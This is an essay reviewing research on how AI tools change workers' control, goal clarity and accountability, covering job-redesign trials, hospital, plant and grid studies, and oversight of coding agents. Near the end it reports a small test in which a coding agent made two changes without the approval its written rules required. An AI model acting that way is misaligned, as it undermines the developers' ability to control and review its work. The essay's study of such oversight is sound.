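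Researchers have only recently begun to adapt the idea of role clarity to AI. *Dual pathways of generative AI use* argues that people may become unsure what others expect of them when AI takes over tasks central to their profession. *Human–AI collaboration role ambiguity and university teachers' professional identity* identifies more specific doubts, such as which tasks a teacher can delegate to AI and which decisions a person should still make. A teacher with a clear job description could still not know whether the college would accept AI-written feedback.

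*Employee–AI Collaboration and Career Sustainability* uses the term "AI job role clarity" for how well employees understand the way AI changes their work, including how to redistribute their time and tasks. Asking about this would be useful in surveys of overseers, because the standard questions don't separate the work itself from the task of overseeing it. But to find out whether AI makes roles less clear, researchers would have to ask the same people before and after their employer introduces a tool.

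### What an AI rollout shares with a reorganisation

Restructuring surveys measure the effects of reorganisation, which is only part of what happens when an employer introduces AI. The similarities are clearest in the changes managers make around the tool, which may include cutting staff, combining teams, moving decisions to another department or redefining who does what. Fløvik and colleagues suggest that employees' control falls during a reorganisation partly because managers control decisions more tightly while planning and carrying it out, and that demands rise because employees must deal with the change on top of their normal work. Both could easily happen during an AI rollout. Operators may have to learn the new system while running the plant, with little say in which system the company buys.

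Their figures are therefore most relevant where an employer uses AI as a reason to reorganise. If the polymer plant installs the recommendation tool and removes one operator from each shift, the remaining operators will probably have less influence over their workload, as the staff of the downsized health units did. The same would probably happen if the plant removed the operator without installing the tool.

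Frequent updates to an AI tool may also resemble repeated reorganisation, although this is more speculative. A new version that looks the same and makes slightly better recommendations would hardly count, but one that can now change settings by itself might, since the operator would have to learn a new division of work. The Norwegian results suggest that several such updates in close succession would do more harm than one.

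These surveys cover nothing equivalent to the AI tool's own behaviour, such as giving a plant operator recommendations that she has too little time to check. An employer could also introduce a tool without changing anyone's formal duties, as when a company adds a coding agent to the software an engineer already uses. If he then feels less in control of his code, nobody could have predicted from a restructuring survey how much less.

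The two kinds of change may also differ in how long their effects last. Employees can get used to new colleagues and duties, and in the Norwegian data their control seemed to recover if nothing else changed. But an operator whose job is to accept or reject recommendations will still have that job in two years, and her ability to judge them may even have declined if Bainbridge was right about skills that people no longer practise. A loss of control that disappears after the first year therefore probably came from the upheaval of the rollout, while one that persists or grows more likely comes from the tool or from how the employer designed the job around it.

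Timing alone wouldn't be conclusive, because a permanent staff cut could also have lasting effects. Researchers could strengthen the test by comparing teams that received the tool without a reorganisation, teams that reorganised without the tool, and teams that experienced both. Hellgren, Näswall and Sverke (2005), in *There's More to the Picture Than Meets the Eye*, made part of this comparison for downsizing when they compared remaining employees whose work had changed with those whose work had not. The same comparison would be useful for AI, because two people in the same company may have been through the same announcements and staff cuts, but only one of them now has to supervise a machine.

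The restructuring surveys did not measure accountability for individual employees, so the analogy does not help there. The closest measure was the health trust's question "Do you know what your responsibilities are?", but an overseer's answer could improve while her position gets worse. If the plant operator's manager told her in writing that she alone would be held responsible for every setting she accepted, she would know her responsibilities better and score higher on role clarity, but she would have no more time to check each setting.

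## Workplace trials that redesign the supervisor's job

The restructuring surveys could not separate the effect of a tool from that of the job built around it. Workplace trials separate the two better when the employer keeps the same technology and changes who is allowed to do what. If Parker and Grote are right, operators in such a trial could gain control, and perhaps do better work, without any new equipment.

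### Letting operators fix their own machines

The best-known trials took place in factories. In *Advanced manufacturing technology, work design, and performance*, Wall, Corbett and colleagues (1990) tested what happened when operators of computer-controlled assembly machines moved from specialist control to operator control. Under specialist control, then the more common arrangement, operators ran and monitored the machines, and engineers or other specialists dealt with any problems. Under operator control, the operators handled most problems themselves.

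Downtime fell after the change, most of all on "high-variance" systems, which are more prone to operating problems. Operators also reported less work pressure and more satisfaction with the work itself.

The lower pressure is surprising because the operators now had more responsibility. Waiting for an engineer may itself have been a source of pressure, since the machine was stopped and the operator still had a production target to meet. The result fits Grote's principle that accountability should match control, because these operators gained both the duty to deal with problems and the authority to do so.

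Operators could have reduced downtime by restarting the machines sooner or by preventing faults. Total downtime can't show which, because it is the number of stoppages multiplied by their average length. Suppose a line stops ten times in a shift for six minutes each time, losing an hour. If the operators respond faster and each stoppage lasts four minutes, the line loses 40 minutes. If they then learn to prevent half the faults, it loses 20.

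Wall, Jackson and Davids (1992), in *Operator work design and robotics system performance*, separated the effects of quicker response and fault prevention on a robotics line. They compared 101 shifts before operators took on more responsibility for faults with 127 shifts afterwards. The line ran for more of the time as the weeks passed. Quicker responses first reduced the downtime per incident, and fault prevention later brought further gains.

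That order suggests the operators were learning. An operator allowed to clear faults can do so on the first day, but needs experience to recognise the signs of the next one. These operators got more of the hands-on practice that Bainbridge recommended than operators who called a specialist for every fault.

However, the operators took on the extra responsibility because of a new payment system, not a planned job redesign, so the pay itself may have made them work harder or take more interest in preventing faults. A before-and-after comparison of one line cannot rule this out.

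Operator control also changes several features of a job at once. *Advanced manufacturing technology and work design*, by Wall, Corbett and colleagues, sets out a theoretical framework that lists control, cognitive demand, production responsibility and social interaction as separate constructs. An operator who takes over fault-fixing has more control, more to think about and more responsibility, so a fall in downtime doesn't show which of these changes helped.

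Faults in these machines are also easier to notice than faults in AI tools, which limits what employers can infer. A stopped machine is obvious, and the operator can see whether a repair has worked. The plant operator's recommendation tool keeps running when its advice is bad, and she may learn of the mistake only when the laboratory tests the batch. Authority to correct the tool would help her less than it helped the factory operators unless she also had some way to spot its errors. The software engineer is in a better position when a coding agent's change fails a test, because he can see the failure and trace its cause, but he would learn little from a fault that no test detects.

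### Trials with comparison groups

Two British trials measured perceived control directly and compared employees whose jobs had changed with others whose jobs had not. Both involved civil servants rather than machine operators.

Bond and Bunce (2001), in *Job control mediates change in a work reorganization intervention for stress reduction*, studied 97 administrative employees of a UK government department where a staff survey had found stress. They matched the six units of one division by size and assigned three at random to a work redesign. Twelve volunteers from those three units met five times over three months to choose the changes, and their colleagues could comment before the changes were final.

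Each of the three units set up a procedure that let all staff recommend how managers should group and assign their tasks. In one unit, administrative assistants began holding short morning meetings to divide up the day's work themselves. Employees could also use a new, brief email form to ask their supervisor how well they had done a task, and supervisors agreed to answer these forms twice a week.

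*Can Job Redesign Interventions Influence a Broad Range of Employee Outcomes* (Holman and Axtell, 2016) describes a similar trial in a government call centre with about 120 agents in twelve teams. The researchers chose four teams at random for the redesign. Agents in these teams took over administrative tasks from their team leaders, such as organising breaks and recording flexible hours. They also gained more discretion over complaint emails, which they previously had to pass to a central unit, often to their frustration. Agents and team leaders worked together to clarify the criteria for judging calls.

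Perceived control rose in the redesigned groups of both trials and fell slightly in the comparison groups:

| Trial and group | Average job control before | Average job control after |
|---|---|---|
| Government department, redesigned units | 10.31 | 12.70 |
| Government department, other units | 10.86 | 10.65 |
| Call centre, redesigned teams | 1.59 | 1.85 |
| Call centre, other teams | 1.68 | 1.55 |

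The two trials used different scales. In the government department, the increase was about one standard deviation and was still present eight or nine months after the changes began. The call-centre agents answered on a five-point scale and still reported little control after the redesign. But they gained 0.39 points relative to the other teams, more than the 0.28 points that staff in the Norwegian health trust lost after downsizing. This comparison is rough because the questions were different.

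Both teams also tested for mediation, meaning whether the redesign helped people by increasing their control. If it did, the redesigned and comparison groups should no longer differ in health or performance once the analysis adjusts for control. Bond and Bunce found this pattern for mental health, sickness absence and self-rated performance. Average sickness absence fell from 3.2 to 2.0 days a year in the redesigned units and rose from 3.0 to 3.4 in the others, but this difference was no longer significant after adjusting for control. Job satisfaction did not change.

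In the call centre, increased control accounted for improvements in agents' well-being, their performance as rated by team leaders, and their belief that the organisation had met its obligations to them. The evidence on performance is stronger than Bond and Bunce's because the agents did not rate themselves.

Neither trial proves that control caused the other improvements. Employees reported their control and their well-being in the same survey, so better well-being could again have made them feel more in control, rather than the reverse. In the government department, the absence figures covered the year before the second survey, so some of the absences came before control was measured. The evidence that redesign increased perceived control is stronger, because the researchers assigned the groups at random.

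Even this evidence comes from small samples. Only 27 of the 48 people in Bond and Bunce's redesigned units and 26 of the 49 in the other units answered the second questionnaire. In Holman and Axtell's call centre trial, 62 agents answered both surveys, including 23 in the redesigned teams. The second survey took place just over a month after the last change, so the trial cannot show whether the increase lasted.

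More control does not always improve well-being. Bond and Bunce cite a study by Jackson and Martin (1996) of a manufacturing plant that had introduced just-in-time production, in which factories make goods only as they are needed. Seven months later, changes in workers' control over the timing of their work were not associated with changes in psychological strain or job satisfaction. This result covers only one kind of control, and it concerns whether control benefits workers, not whether redesign can increase it. It contrasts with Parker, Chmiel and Wall's finding that employees who gained control during downsizing tended to feel better.

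Bond and Bunce attribute the success of their trial to letting employees choose the changes. That is plausible, since employees may feel they have less control when a manager imposes changes meant to give them more. But Bond and Bunce also cite an earlier trial in a public agency that used the same participative method and did not reduce stress.

The call-centre trial is less informative about goal clarity. The redesign included clearer criteria, but Holman and Axtell measured the quality of feedback instead, such as whether it was constructive. The redesigned teams' ratings barely changed, from 3.62 to 3.67 on a seven-point scale, while the other teams' ratings fell from 4.08 to 3.71. Holman and Axtell suggest that the redesign prevented a decline, because feedback in a call centre becomes repetitive. However, both groups ended at almost the same level, so the other teams' first ratings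 may have been unusually high by chance and then returned to normal.

### Design principles for oversight work

Those trials did not involve AI or jobs that consisted of checking a system's output. The closest thing to design principles for that kind of work comes from Faas and colleagues' workshops on AI grading, described earlier. Participants wanted to have a clear role, understand how the AI made its decisions, contribute meaningfully to the process, and have contact with other overseers and the AI. In a second session, they built paper models of the screen they would like to use.

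The researchers combined these requests with SMART, an existing model of good work design, to produce twelve design considerations under five headings:

- Stimulating work uses a variety of skills and has a purpose that matters to the overseer.
- Mastery requires overseers to understand the AI and their own role, and to receive feedback on how well they are doing.
- Autonomous work lets overseers choose their methods and when to do the work.
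- Relational work connects them with colleagues and with the people whom the AI affects.
- Tolerable work has a manageable load and does not set the overseer's duties against the AI's.

Of the five principles, autonomy is close to job control and mastery includes goal clarity, but none is specifically about felt responsibility. An employer could therefore follow all five without finding out whether overseers feel responsible for the AI's mistakes.

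### Eight tutors and an AI assistant

Faas and colleagues tried out these principles in the study of eight university tutors mentioned earlier, which provides the fullest evidence on goal clarity in AI oversight. The tutors taught weekly classes and marked exercises for a statistics course. They were also responsible for reviewing how an AI assistant helped the course's 159 students with set exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week, identify anything the assistant should have done differently, and write feedback on it. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, too many for the tutors to read them all.

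The researchers attended twelve weekly meetings, gave the tutors four questionnaires, and held workshops after six and twelve weeks. They changed the tutors' screen in the ninth week, so the tutors had about three weeks to use the new version before the study ended.

The tutors had plenty of control over how they did the work. They could choose their methods and develop their own guidelines, and one reported being able to decide even which goal to pursue. They had this freedom partly because nobody had told them what a good answer from the assistant looked like. The same lack of guidance can therefore leave an overseer with a high autonomy score and an unclear goal.

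The tutors raised the problem in the first weekly meetings, soon after they learned about the task. At the first workshop, they described it as a matter of personal judgement. One found it very difficult to strike the right balance, and another said writing feedback felt "like giving an opinion". For example, if the assistant gave a student a large hint, one tutor might think it was helpful and another might think it gave away the answer.

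By the second workshop, the tutors' complaint had changed, and they now said they lacked a common standard. One had noticed treating something as a problem in one conversation and taking the opposite view in another. A second wanted guidance "so that we are all on the same page", and a third thought a clear goal would make the process fairer. They now saw the uncertainty as something for the course team to settle, rather than a difficulty for each tutor to resolve alone.

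Another persistent problem was that tutors could not see whether their corrections had any effect, and for most of the semester the corrections had none. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the tutors' feedback before it influenced what students saw, so the team used it only once, in the ninth week. The researchers picked out recurring themes in the feedback and rewrote the assistant's standing instructions, mainly telling it to explain context more briefly and reveal less in its hints.

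This was one of six changes that Faas and colleagues made, and the only one that altered the AI itself. The others gave tutors new features on their screen:

| Change | What it did | How it worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors select conversations by features such as length | Seven of the eight valued the choice, and it made the work more stimulating |
| Peer sharing | Let tutors post a conversation, with a comment, for the others to discuss | Created a sense of community |
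| Feedback inbox | Gave tutors comments on their own feedback | Useful, but the comments were too infrequent |
| Save for later | Let tutors set a conversation aside | Did little for autonomy or workload; one tutor used it to collect cases to discuss with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let tutors write to a student about a mistake or misunderstanding | Allowed more direct corrections, but did little to connect tutors with students, who were anonymous and could not reply |
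| Change in the AI's behaviour | Rewrote the assistant's instructions using the tutors' feedback | Made the purpose of the work clearer, but tutors wanted continuous updates |

The filter and peer sharing were the most popular, but neither dealt with the main reasons the tutors were unsure of their job. After twelve weeks, all eight tutors still asked whether their feedback mattered, and they still had no agreed standard.

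Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen could not have solved the second problem. A screen can display a standard, show tutors where they disagree and help them discuss it, but somebody with authority over the course has to decide what the assistant should do. Until somebody does, whichever tutor happens to read the conversation makes that decision.

This conclusion also exposes a gap in role theory. Explaining expectations helps only if the employer has some and has failed to communicate them. Nobody had decided what to expect of the tutors, so a manager had nothing to explain. Even rewriting the assistant's instructions required someone to decide which of the tutors' judgements to use.

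The questionnaire results were more favourable. Ratings of mastery rose between the two workshops for seven of the eight tutors and stayed the same for the other. However, only one of the scale's three items covered clear goals. The other two covered whether tutors received information about their performance from the task or from colleagues, which the new inbox was meant to provide. The average could therefore have risen even if the goal was as unclear as before.

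Tutors praised the contact with one another, yet all but one rated the task only as relational as before, or less so. The researchers suggest that sharing conversations made tutors notice how little contact the task otherwise involved. If so, a small improvement to a job could lower its survey scores.

Eight tutors are too few for a statistical test of these differences, and no comparison group kept the original screen. The second workshop also came near the end of the semester, when tutors had more work of their own as students. The same researchers developed the design principles, built the features and judged their success, which could have made them more likely to see improvements. The tutors' persistent complaints are therefore more convincing than the evidence that particular features helped.

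The stakes were also lower than in many oversight jobs. A tutor who missed a poor hint did not endanger anyone, and the course offered other sources of satisfaction. But other workplaces could easily lack a standard too. Engineers who review the same coding agent's work might disagree about how much duplicated code is acceptable, and so correct the agent towards different goals.

### Which losses redesign can repair

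Trials with comparison groups have shown that redesign can improve only one of the three constructs, perceived control. Those trials gave office workers more say, so they do not directly show that redesign restores control that people lost to a machine. The Sheffield studies are closer to that situation. Employers gave operators back some of the work that specialists had taken over, and the machines ran better. Together, the office trials and the Sheffield studies are a good reason to try the same approach with AI tools, but they do not show that it works there. The tutors could not provide that evidence because they already had considerable freedom.

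The evidence on goal clarity is weaker. Bond and Bunce mention a role-clarification programme at a university that reduced dissatisfaction three months later, but this does not show that overseers of AI would understand their goals better. In a more direct trial, the employer would set a standard for the AI's output and give it to half of the overseers. Researchers could then compare how clear each group found its goal and how often its members agreed about the same output. Agreement would matter as much as the clarity ratings, because overseers can each feel sure of the goal while understanding it differently.

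None of these trials established whether redesign makes people feel more responsible for results. The factory operators took on more responsibility for faults, but that was a change in their duties, and a person can accept a duty and still blame the machine when something goes wrong. The drone experiment suggests that a meaningful choice would strengthen the feeling of responsibility, so a trial that gives operators more authority would be a good opportunity to ask them how responsible they feel.

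The order of the changes may matter at the polymer plant. If the manager first let the operator adjust the tool's balance between saving energy and keeping batches within specification, the operator would have more control. But if nobody had decided how much energy saving would justify the risk of a spoiled batch, she would be like the tutors, free to choose a goal but unsure whether it was the right one.

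## Observation of AI tools in clinics, plants and control rooms

In the workplace trials, employers and researchers redesigned jobs deliberately. An AI tool can also change a job without anyone planning it, as people adapt their habits to the tool. Researchers who observe a tool in real use can record these changes as they happen, but they seldom have a comparison group to show what caused them.

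### A year with an AI treatment planner

The largest of these studies, *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026), followed an AI tool for planning cancer treatment through its first twelve months of routine use at a North American hospital system with five sites. The paper calls the tool RadPlan to keep it anonymous. The 42 participants were 15 radiation oncologists (doctors who treat cancer with radiation), 12 medical physicists, eight administrators and seven dosimetrists, who design the treatment plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

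A radiotherapy plan must deliver enough radiation to the tumour while protecting healthy tissue, and several quite different plans may suit the same patient. RadPlan generates a first plan for clinicians to review and adjust. In Baum and Laux's terms, the clinicians are in the loop because the plan has no effect until one of them approves it.

In the early months, the hospital's planning became 15% faster and the plans slightly better, but the researchers noticed that habits were also changing. One dosimetrist, who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two after seeing RadPlan's. She later said she was perhaps skipping some of her "usual tinkering". No errors resulted and the plans remained acceptable, so managers had no reason to worry.

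Making fewer plans by hand is probably one reason planning became faster, but it becomes a problem if staff also get worse at recognising a poor plan. Some thought they had. A senior oncologist used to sense immediately when something was wrong with a complex plan, but said this happened less often after months of using RadPlan. A physicist said RadPlan's suggestions had all begun to look right, "even when they're not perfect".

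Staff approved routine plans quickly and took more care over rare ones, and one senior oncologist ignored RadPlan altogether for a patient with unusual anatomy. Less experienced staff sometimes trusted it even in complex cases. They had done less manual planning, so they had less to judge it against. The newcomer at the polymer plant was in a similar position, having learned from the tool what a normal run looks like.

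From about the sixth month, people's concerns became more definite. One physicist said they always checked the AI and sometimes doubted themselves when they disagreed with it. This physicist had as much authority to overrule RadPlan as before, but apparently less confidence to do so. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand than a year earlier. One said she would struggle to keep up with her caseload without RadPlan. In a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a plan without AI. They managed it, but took longer than they used to and felt uncomfortable.

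The evidence of skill loss is therefore mostly self-reported. Ehsan and colleagues report no timings from before RadPlan arrived, so the workshop comparison may depend on memory. They also had no comparison group that kept planning by hand. Many participants had expected AI to sideline or replace them, and months of interviews and workshops about its effects could have made them more likely to notice a decline. But few professionals would enjoy admitting that they had become slower, and at least three out of seven dosimetrists is a large share.

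The hospital could have tested for skill loss by timing dosimetrists on comparable manual plans before the rollout and every few months afterwards. With five sites, it could also have introduced RadPlan later at some of them and compared the results.

The dosimetrists' reports fit Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without practice. Ehsan and colleagues also cite a separate study in which endoscopists became worse at working without AI assistance. A minority of the staff devised their own ways to stay in practice. One made at least one plan a week without RadPlan, and an oncologist did a review with the AI switched off after three instant approvals in a row. Another team bet a coffee each week on who could best predict RadPlan's plan before running it, which made them form their own view first.

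### A record of who decided what, and why

Some clinicians complained that they accepted RadPlan's suggestions without knowing the reasons for them. In response, the researchers added a feature called Social Transparency. It showed who had done what in earlier cases, when, and why, next to the AI's dose predictions. A colleague's note might explain that a patient's visa, which was not in RadPlan's data, had limited the choice of treatment. Only clinicians, not managers, could see these records. Clinicians could hide their names, and the hospital kept the records separate from performance data.

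Clinicians said the feature helped them judge when to rely on the AI. Seeing colleagues overrule it reminded them that their own quick approvals might be a warning sign, and some felt that watching others handle difficult cases had improved their manual skills. One oncologist said that in one month the team had caught 23 violations of dose limits that RadPlan had missed. This suggests that these clinicians could still find the AI's mistakes, but the error rate is unknown because the paper does not say how many plans the team checked.

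The records also gave staff some influence over their employer. Ehsan and colleagues report that the same team prevented a staff cut by using the records to show how often people had to correct the AI.

Whether the feature protected skills is less clear. Workshop participants were already reviewing its records in about the sixth month, so the dosimetrists who reported slower planning in the ninth month had probably been able to use it for some time. The study had no comparison group without the feature, so nobody can tell whether their skills would have declined more without it. A colleague's explanation can show a dosimetrist that RadPlan's plan is unsuitable, but it does not give her practice at making a better one. Ehsan and colleagues, who both designed and evaluated the feature, agree that it could not solve the problem alone.

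Accountability was still unsettled during the workshops. A physicist asked who would be legally responsible if the AI failed. An administrator replied that whoever was responsible would need "veto power without retaliation", which is close to Grote's principle that accountability should match control. A record of decisions could support a clinician who had overruled RadPlan for a good reason, but it could also be evidence against one who had approved a plan without giving a reason. The hospital did not let managers see the records, but an investigator might still ask for them after an accident.

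The hospital had not settled its goals either. One administrator said the board wanted productivity to rise by 20% while clinicians wanted quality, and that "those goals collide". Participants thought staff should spend the time saved on manual practice and reviewing each other's work. If the hospital used that time to treat more patients instead, dosimetrists would get even less practice.

### How two plants decided who would use a tool

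Clinicians at the hospital helped to design the new feature, but operators at a chemical plant had no such opportunity when their managers discussed a new data-analysis tool. For *Process industry disrupted*, Vegter, Blok and Wesselink studied this plant, where a university researcher was still developing the tool. They also studied a pharmaceutical plant that had recently introduced a similar one.

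At both plants, operators ran production in shifts, checking equipment, adjusting settings and responding to alarms. Engineers improved the process, and when Vegter and colleagues asked what made their work meaningful, the engineers often described a recent improvement project. An engineer may therefore value a tool that reveals something new about the process, even if it is sometimes wrong, while an operator needs to know what to do about an alert during a night shift.

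In spring 2020, the tool's developer presented his model at an online meeting. He had wanted operators and people in other roles to attend, but the plant invited only two managers and a senior technologist. Staff explained that operators had little access to video calls. The group agreed that the model was not ready to give operators concrete suggestions. For now, the technologist would use it for troubleshooting and help refine it.

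The plant manager gave sensible reasons for this decision. He said operators have to be cautious because their work is repetitive and carries responsibility. They train for set scenarios and have a healthy dislike of technology whose workings they can't see. If the plant had deliberately raised a temperature and accepted some loss of efficiency, nobody would want a message about it every half hour. Engineers could instead study the tool's output and send suggestions to the control room the next morning.

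Under that arrangement, operators would receive advice based on an analysis they had not seen, and would have had no part in deciding what the tool should look for. The invented plant operator had no part in configuring her tool either. Although the model was unfinished, the managers were already deciding who would interpret it and who would act on it.

Some engineers wanted operators to have less influence. One said that only four or five of the 30 operators really understood the process. Another comment was that operators at the control panel "shouldn't change anything" unless something stopped or looked abnormal. But engineers could not simply impose their ideas. One suggested automating a list of about twenty checks that the panel operator usually wrote out, but gave up because people were attached to it. He thought the list was redundant, and it may have been, but it may also have helped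 operators keep track of the plant.

Vegter and colleagues conclude that data tools could increase engineers' power over operators' work. They describe this as a risk, but did not measure a shift in power at either plant. The chemical plant was not yet using the tool, and its manager said the operators would soon have more to do. Nobody was losing their job, but he was hiring fewer people, so each shift would have fewer operators. The operators feared having sole responsibility for the plant with only three workers. The manager also expected them to deal with computer crashes as well as leaking pipes.

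At the pharmaceutical plant, almost all the operators had stopped using the tool. Only a senior operator still logged in, and less often than before. The tool had been useful at first. It once sent an email about falling pH before the regular monitoring system showed a problem, and the operator fixed it quickly. But nobody could watch a second program for eight hours while running the process, and the control room did not show the tool on a large screen. A data-analytics manager said people sometimes learned that a process needed attention but not why. She wanted operators to be able to disagree with the model.

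Operators kept control of how they worked by ignoring the tool, but they missed its early warnings. They might also be easier to blame if a batch spoiled after an unread warning, because an investigator could ask why nobody had looked, much as the inquiry at UBS did. When developing tools, plant staff used to show operators a model and ask for their response. Now they first ask which production problems are hard to identify and whether a model could help.

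Vegter and colleagues interviewed six people at each plant and toured both plants during the pandemic by video, using a tablet carried by an operator. Four of the six companies they approached declined, so the two that agreed may be more open to criticism than most. The observations date from 2019 to 2021, so they concern data models rather than current AI.

### Advice in a power-grid control room

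Control-room operators at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, had an AI tool that only gave advice. The tool, GridOptions, suggests ways to relieve congestion, which occurs when a line or transformer is loaded near or above its limit. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, observed eight operators over two half-shifts and spoke to four of them. The operators compared the tool's options with their own judgement, then decided for themselves.

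In one incident that Koster followed, the load on a connection rose to 110%, although the forecast had shown no congestion there. The senior operator prepared for trouble but waited. When the load reached 120%, he tested two ways of rerouting the power in a simulation, and neither relieved it enough. He then isolated part of the network, which removed the overload but left the grid temporarily less able to withstand another failure. As a longer-term solution, he arranged for two producers to reduce their output. He also traced the cause to a facility that had declared it would produce nothing but was producing 70 megawatts.

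The account of this incident does not mention GridOptions. The tool uses forecast data, so it might not have helped much when the forecast was wrong. The operator solved the problem because he could compare several systems and knew what to try next. A less experienced operator who relied on the tool's recommendations might have struggled.

Koster reports that operators check both the system's output and their own choice before acting because they bear the responsibility. Operators in this control room also had the authority to act and simulations in which to test their options. However, checking was slow because the forecasts came only every one to three hours and did not explain why a problem would occur. Operators had to search through several programs for the reason while the grid remained at risk.

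In the most urgent moments, operators sometimes watched only the main display of loads. A recommendation that arrived then would reach them when they were least able to examine it, as happened to some students in the simulated formaldehyde plant. Operators also have the most formal authority in a crisis. TenneT's operators normally have to ask power producers to cut output, but can order them to in an emergency. An advisory tool could therefore influence operators most when they have the most power and the least time to think.

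Koster writes that grid operators took pride in solving congestion. But although they had the final decision, they had little sense of agency over the future state of the grid, because their tools did not let them explore and compare plans in advance. This is Koster's interpretation, since the study did not ask operators to rate their control.

It is also a master's thesis, not a peer-reviewed study, and the observations cover parts of two shifts in one control room. GridOptions was early in development, so operators had good reason to question it. The dosimetrists' experience suggests that the operators might check less after a year of reliable advice, even if the tool remained advisory.

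### When the worker no longer decides

Some workplace systems go further and make the decision themselves. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews of about 90 minutes each with 16 US workers who had used an AI system in their jobs for at least three months. The workers also demonstrated the system. The paper distinguishes three roles for AI, according to who decides and who answers for the decision.

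The six doctors used AI as an assistant that flagged something on a scan or suggested a diagnosis, and they made the final decision. They mainly wanted help with checking. One radiologist wanted the system to warn him when it might be less reliable because a scan was of poor quality or differed from its training data. Experienced doctors preferred brief signals, while trainees needed fuller explanations to learn from.

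For the five bank workers, AI was an arbiter that automatically approved or refused loans, and they had to explain its decisions to customers. One recalled two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan. He could apologize but not explain why. Two branch managers described customers who had gone bankrupt after a natural disaster or a problem with medical insurance, but the software gave little opportunity to add that context. The workers needed reasons they could pass on to customers and a way to correct bad decisions.

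In the remaining five jobs, AI acted as a manager by setting the expected course of action. At one chain, it assigned two crew members to their stations. One of them wanted to know why the same colleague always worked at the bar, which an explanation of one day's rota would not have answered. A recruiting director could reject the system's recommendations, but said that anyone who disagreed with them had to explain why to the team.

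The recruiting director's experience shows that the formal right to decide can matter less than which decision has to be justified. A doctor who overrules an AI assistant is doing what the profession expects, but a recruiter has to justify overruling the software and not accepting its recommendation. Sterz and colleagues expected this kind of burden to discourage overseers from intervening. The software engineer's coding agent could resemble either tool. It is like the doctor's assistant if his team treats each change as a draft, but more like the recruiter's software if he has to justify every rejection to a manager who wants faster work.

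Lee and colleagues call the bank workers' situation "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that people must still answer for outcomes after the authority to decide has moved to the AI. This resembles Douer and Meyer's responsibility-authority double bind. The interviews add detail about the support workers need in that position.

The study compared people in different jobs and interviewed each person once. It did not follow jobs as AI changed from a tool into an agent, although its title suggests that it did. Every doctor worked with an AI assistant and every bank worker with an AI arbiter, so the differences could come from medicine and banking as much as from the AI's role, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. The interviews also predate current AI agents, since the researchers published a design exercise from the same sessions in 2024. Loan software that approves or refuses applications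 does not plan its own work as a coding agent does. The study is therefore better evidence about the separation of decisions and accountability than about the effects of greater AI autonomy.

### Who gained control and who kept the blame

None of these researchers tracked an accident to a finding of blame, so the last column of the table shows who was accountable for the result in ordinary work.

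| Workplace | Who makes the decision | Whose control changed | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | Clinicians, starting from the AI's plan | Some clinicians felt less able to plan without the AI or to trust their own judgement | Clinicians in practice; staff were unsure who would be legally liable |
| Chemical plant | Operators run the process; a technologist was to interpret the new tool | Managers and technical staff decided how to use the tool without operators | Operators, with fewer people on each shift |
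| Pharmaceutical plant | Operators | Most stopped using the tool and worked as before | Operators |
| Power-grid control room | Operators, with advice from AI | No clear change | Operators |
| Bank branches | Loan software | Bank workers could do little to correct a decision | Bank workers explain refusals to customers |
| Scheduling, recruitment and similar work | The AI's output is the default | Workers and professionals found it harder to depart from the default | Workers who depart from it have to justify themselves |

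The mismatch was clearest in bank branches, where the software made the decisions and the workers had to face the customers. In the hospital, clinicians kept their authority, so a mismatch would arise only if they lost the ability to use it. A manager who looked only at the approval rules would not notice that loss.

These workers therefore need different remedies. Bank workers need reasons for each decision and a way to challenge it, because practice at assessing loans would not help them change a refusal. Dosimetrists can already reject a plan, so regular practice without the AI would help them more than extra authority. At the chemical plant, the simplest remedy would have been to invite the operators to the meeting and give them a computer with a camera.

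## How software engineers oversee coding agents

A coding agent may give a software engineer changes to dozens of files at once, along with tests it wrote to check them, whereas clinicians and grid operators usually get one plan or recommendation at a time from an AI tool. Engineers normally submit changes as a pull request, a bundle of edits that colleagues can comment on before someone merges it into the shared code. Research on how engineers supervise agents relies mainly on interviews and records of these pull requests.

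### Oversight before, during and after the task

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, report hour-long interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Sixteen used agents several times a week, and 13 had at least seven years' programming experience. They described four forms of oversight:

- Before giving an agent any task, developers set limits on it. They might list files that it must never delete, or maintain a file of standing instructions about the project.
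- They then planned the task with the agent, often by splitting it into small parts and correcting a draft plan. One developer wrote the key piece of code by hand when the agent's plan kept missing the point.
- While the agent worked, they could watch its log and stop it.
- Afterwards, they reviewed the result by reading the changes, running tests or asking another AI model to judge the code.

The interviewers asked what developers did before, during and after the agent's work, so this neat sequence partly reflects the questions.

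The developers rarely monitored agents live. Most never deliberately followed an agent's reasoning, and those who looked at it only skimmed. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. One developer found that correcting an agent did not get it back on track, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, most of whom did not want constant interruptions. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

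Several interviewed developers felt they had little control over how the agent worked, although they could set limits on it. One had asked another team to install the agent and did not know which model it used. The plant operator is in a similar position. Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute the feeling of having little control partly to developers relying on a prompt for each task instead of standing instructions, which some experienced users considered more effective.

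But the developers may have been right that they lacked control. Shukla and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, written rules describing a cautious developer's preferences. According to an AI judge, Claude Code should have asked for approval four times across two small programming tasks. It asked twice, and made two changes without the review that the rules required. This was one small test by researchers comparing Claude Code with their own agent, Hedwig, but it suggests that an engineer who writes a rule for an agent has less control than one who can technically block the action.

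Hedwig can block actions, and it learns from a developer's past approvals and refusals when to ask for approval. In the same test, it asked at all four points where it needed to and at two where it didn't. The obvious risk is that an engineer who approved changes without reading them would teach it to ask less often.

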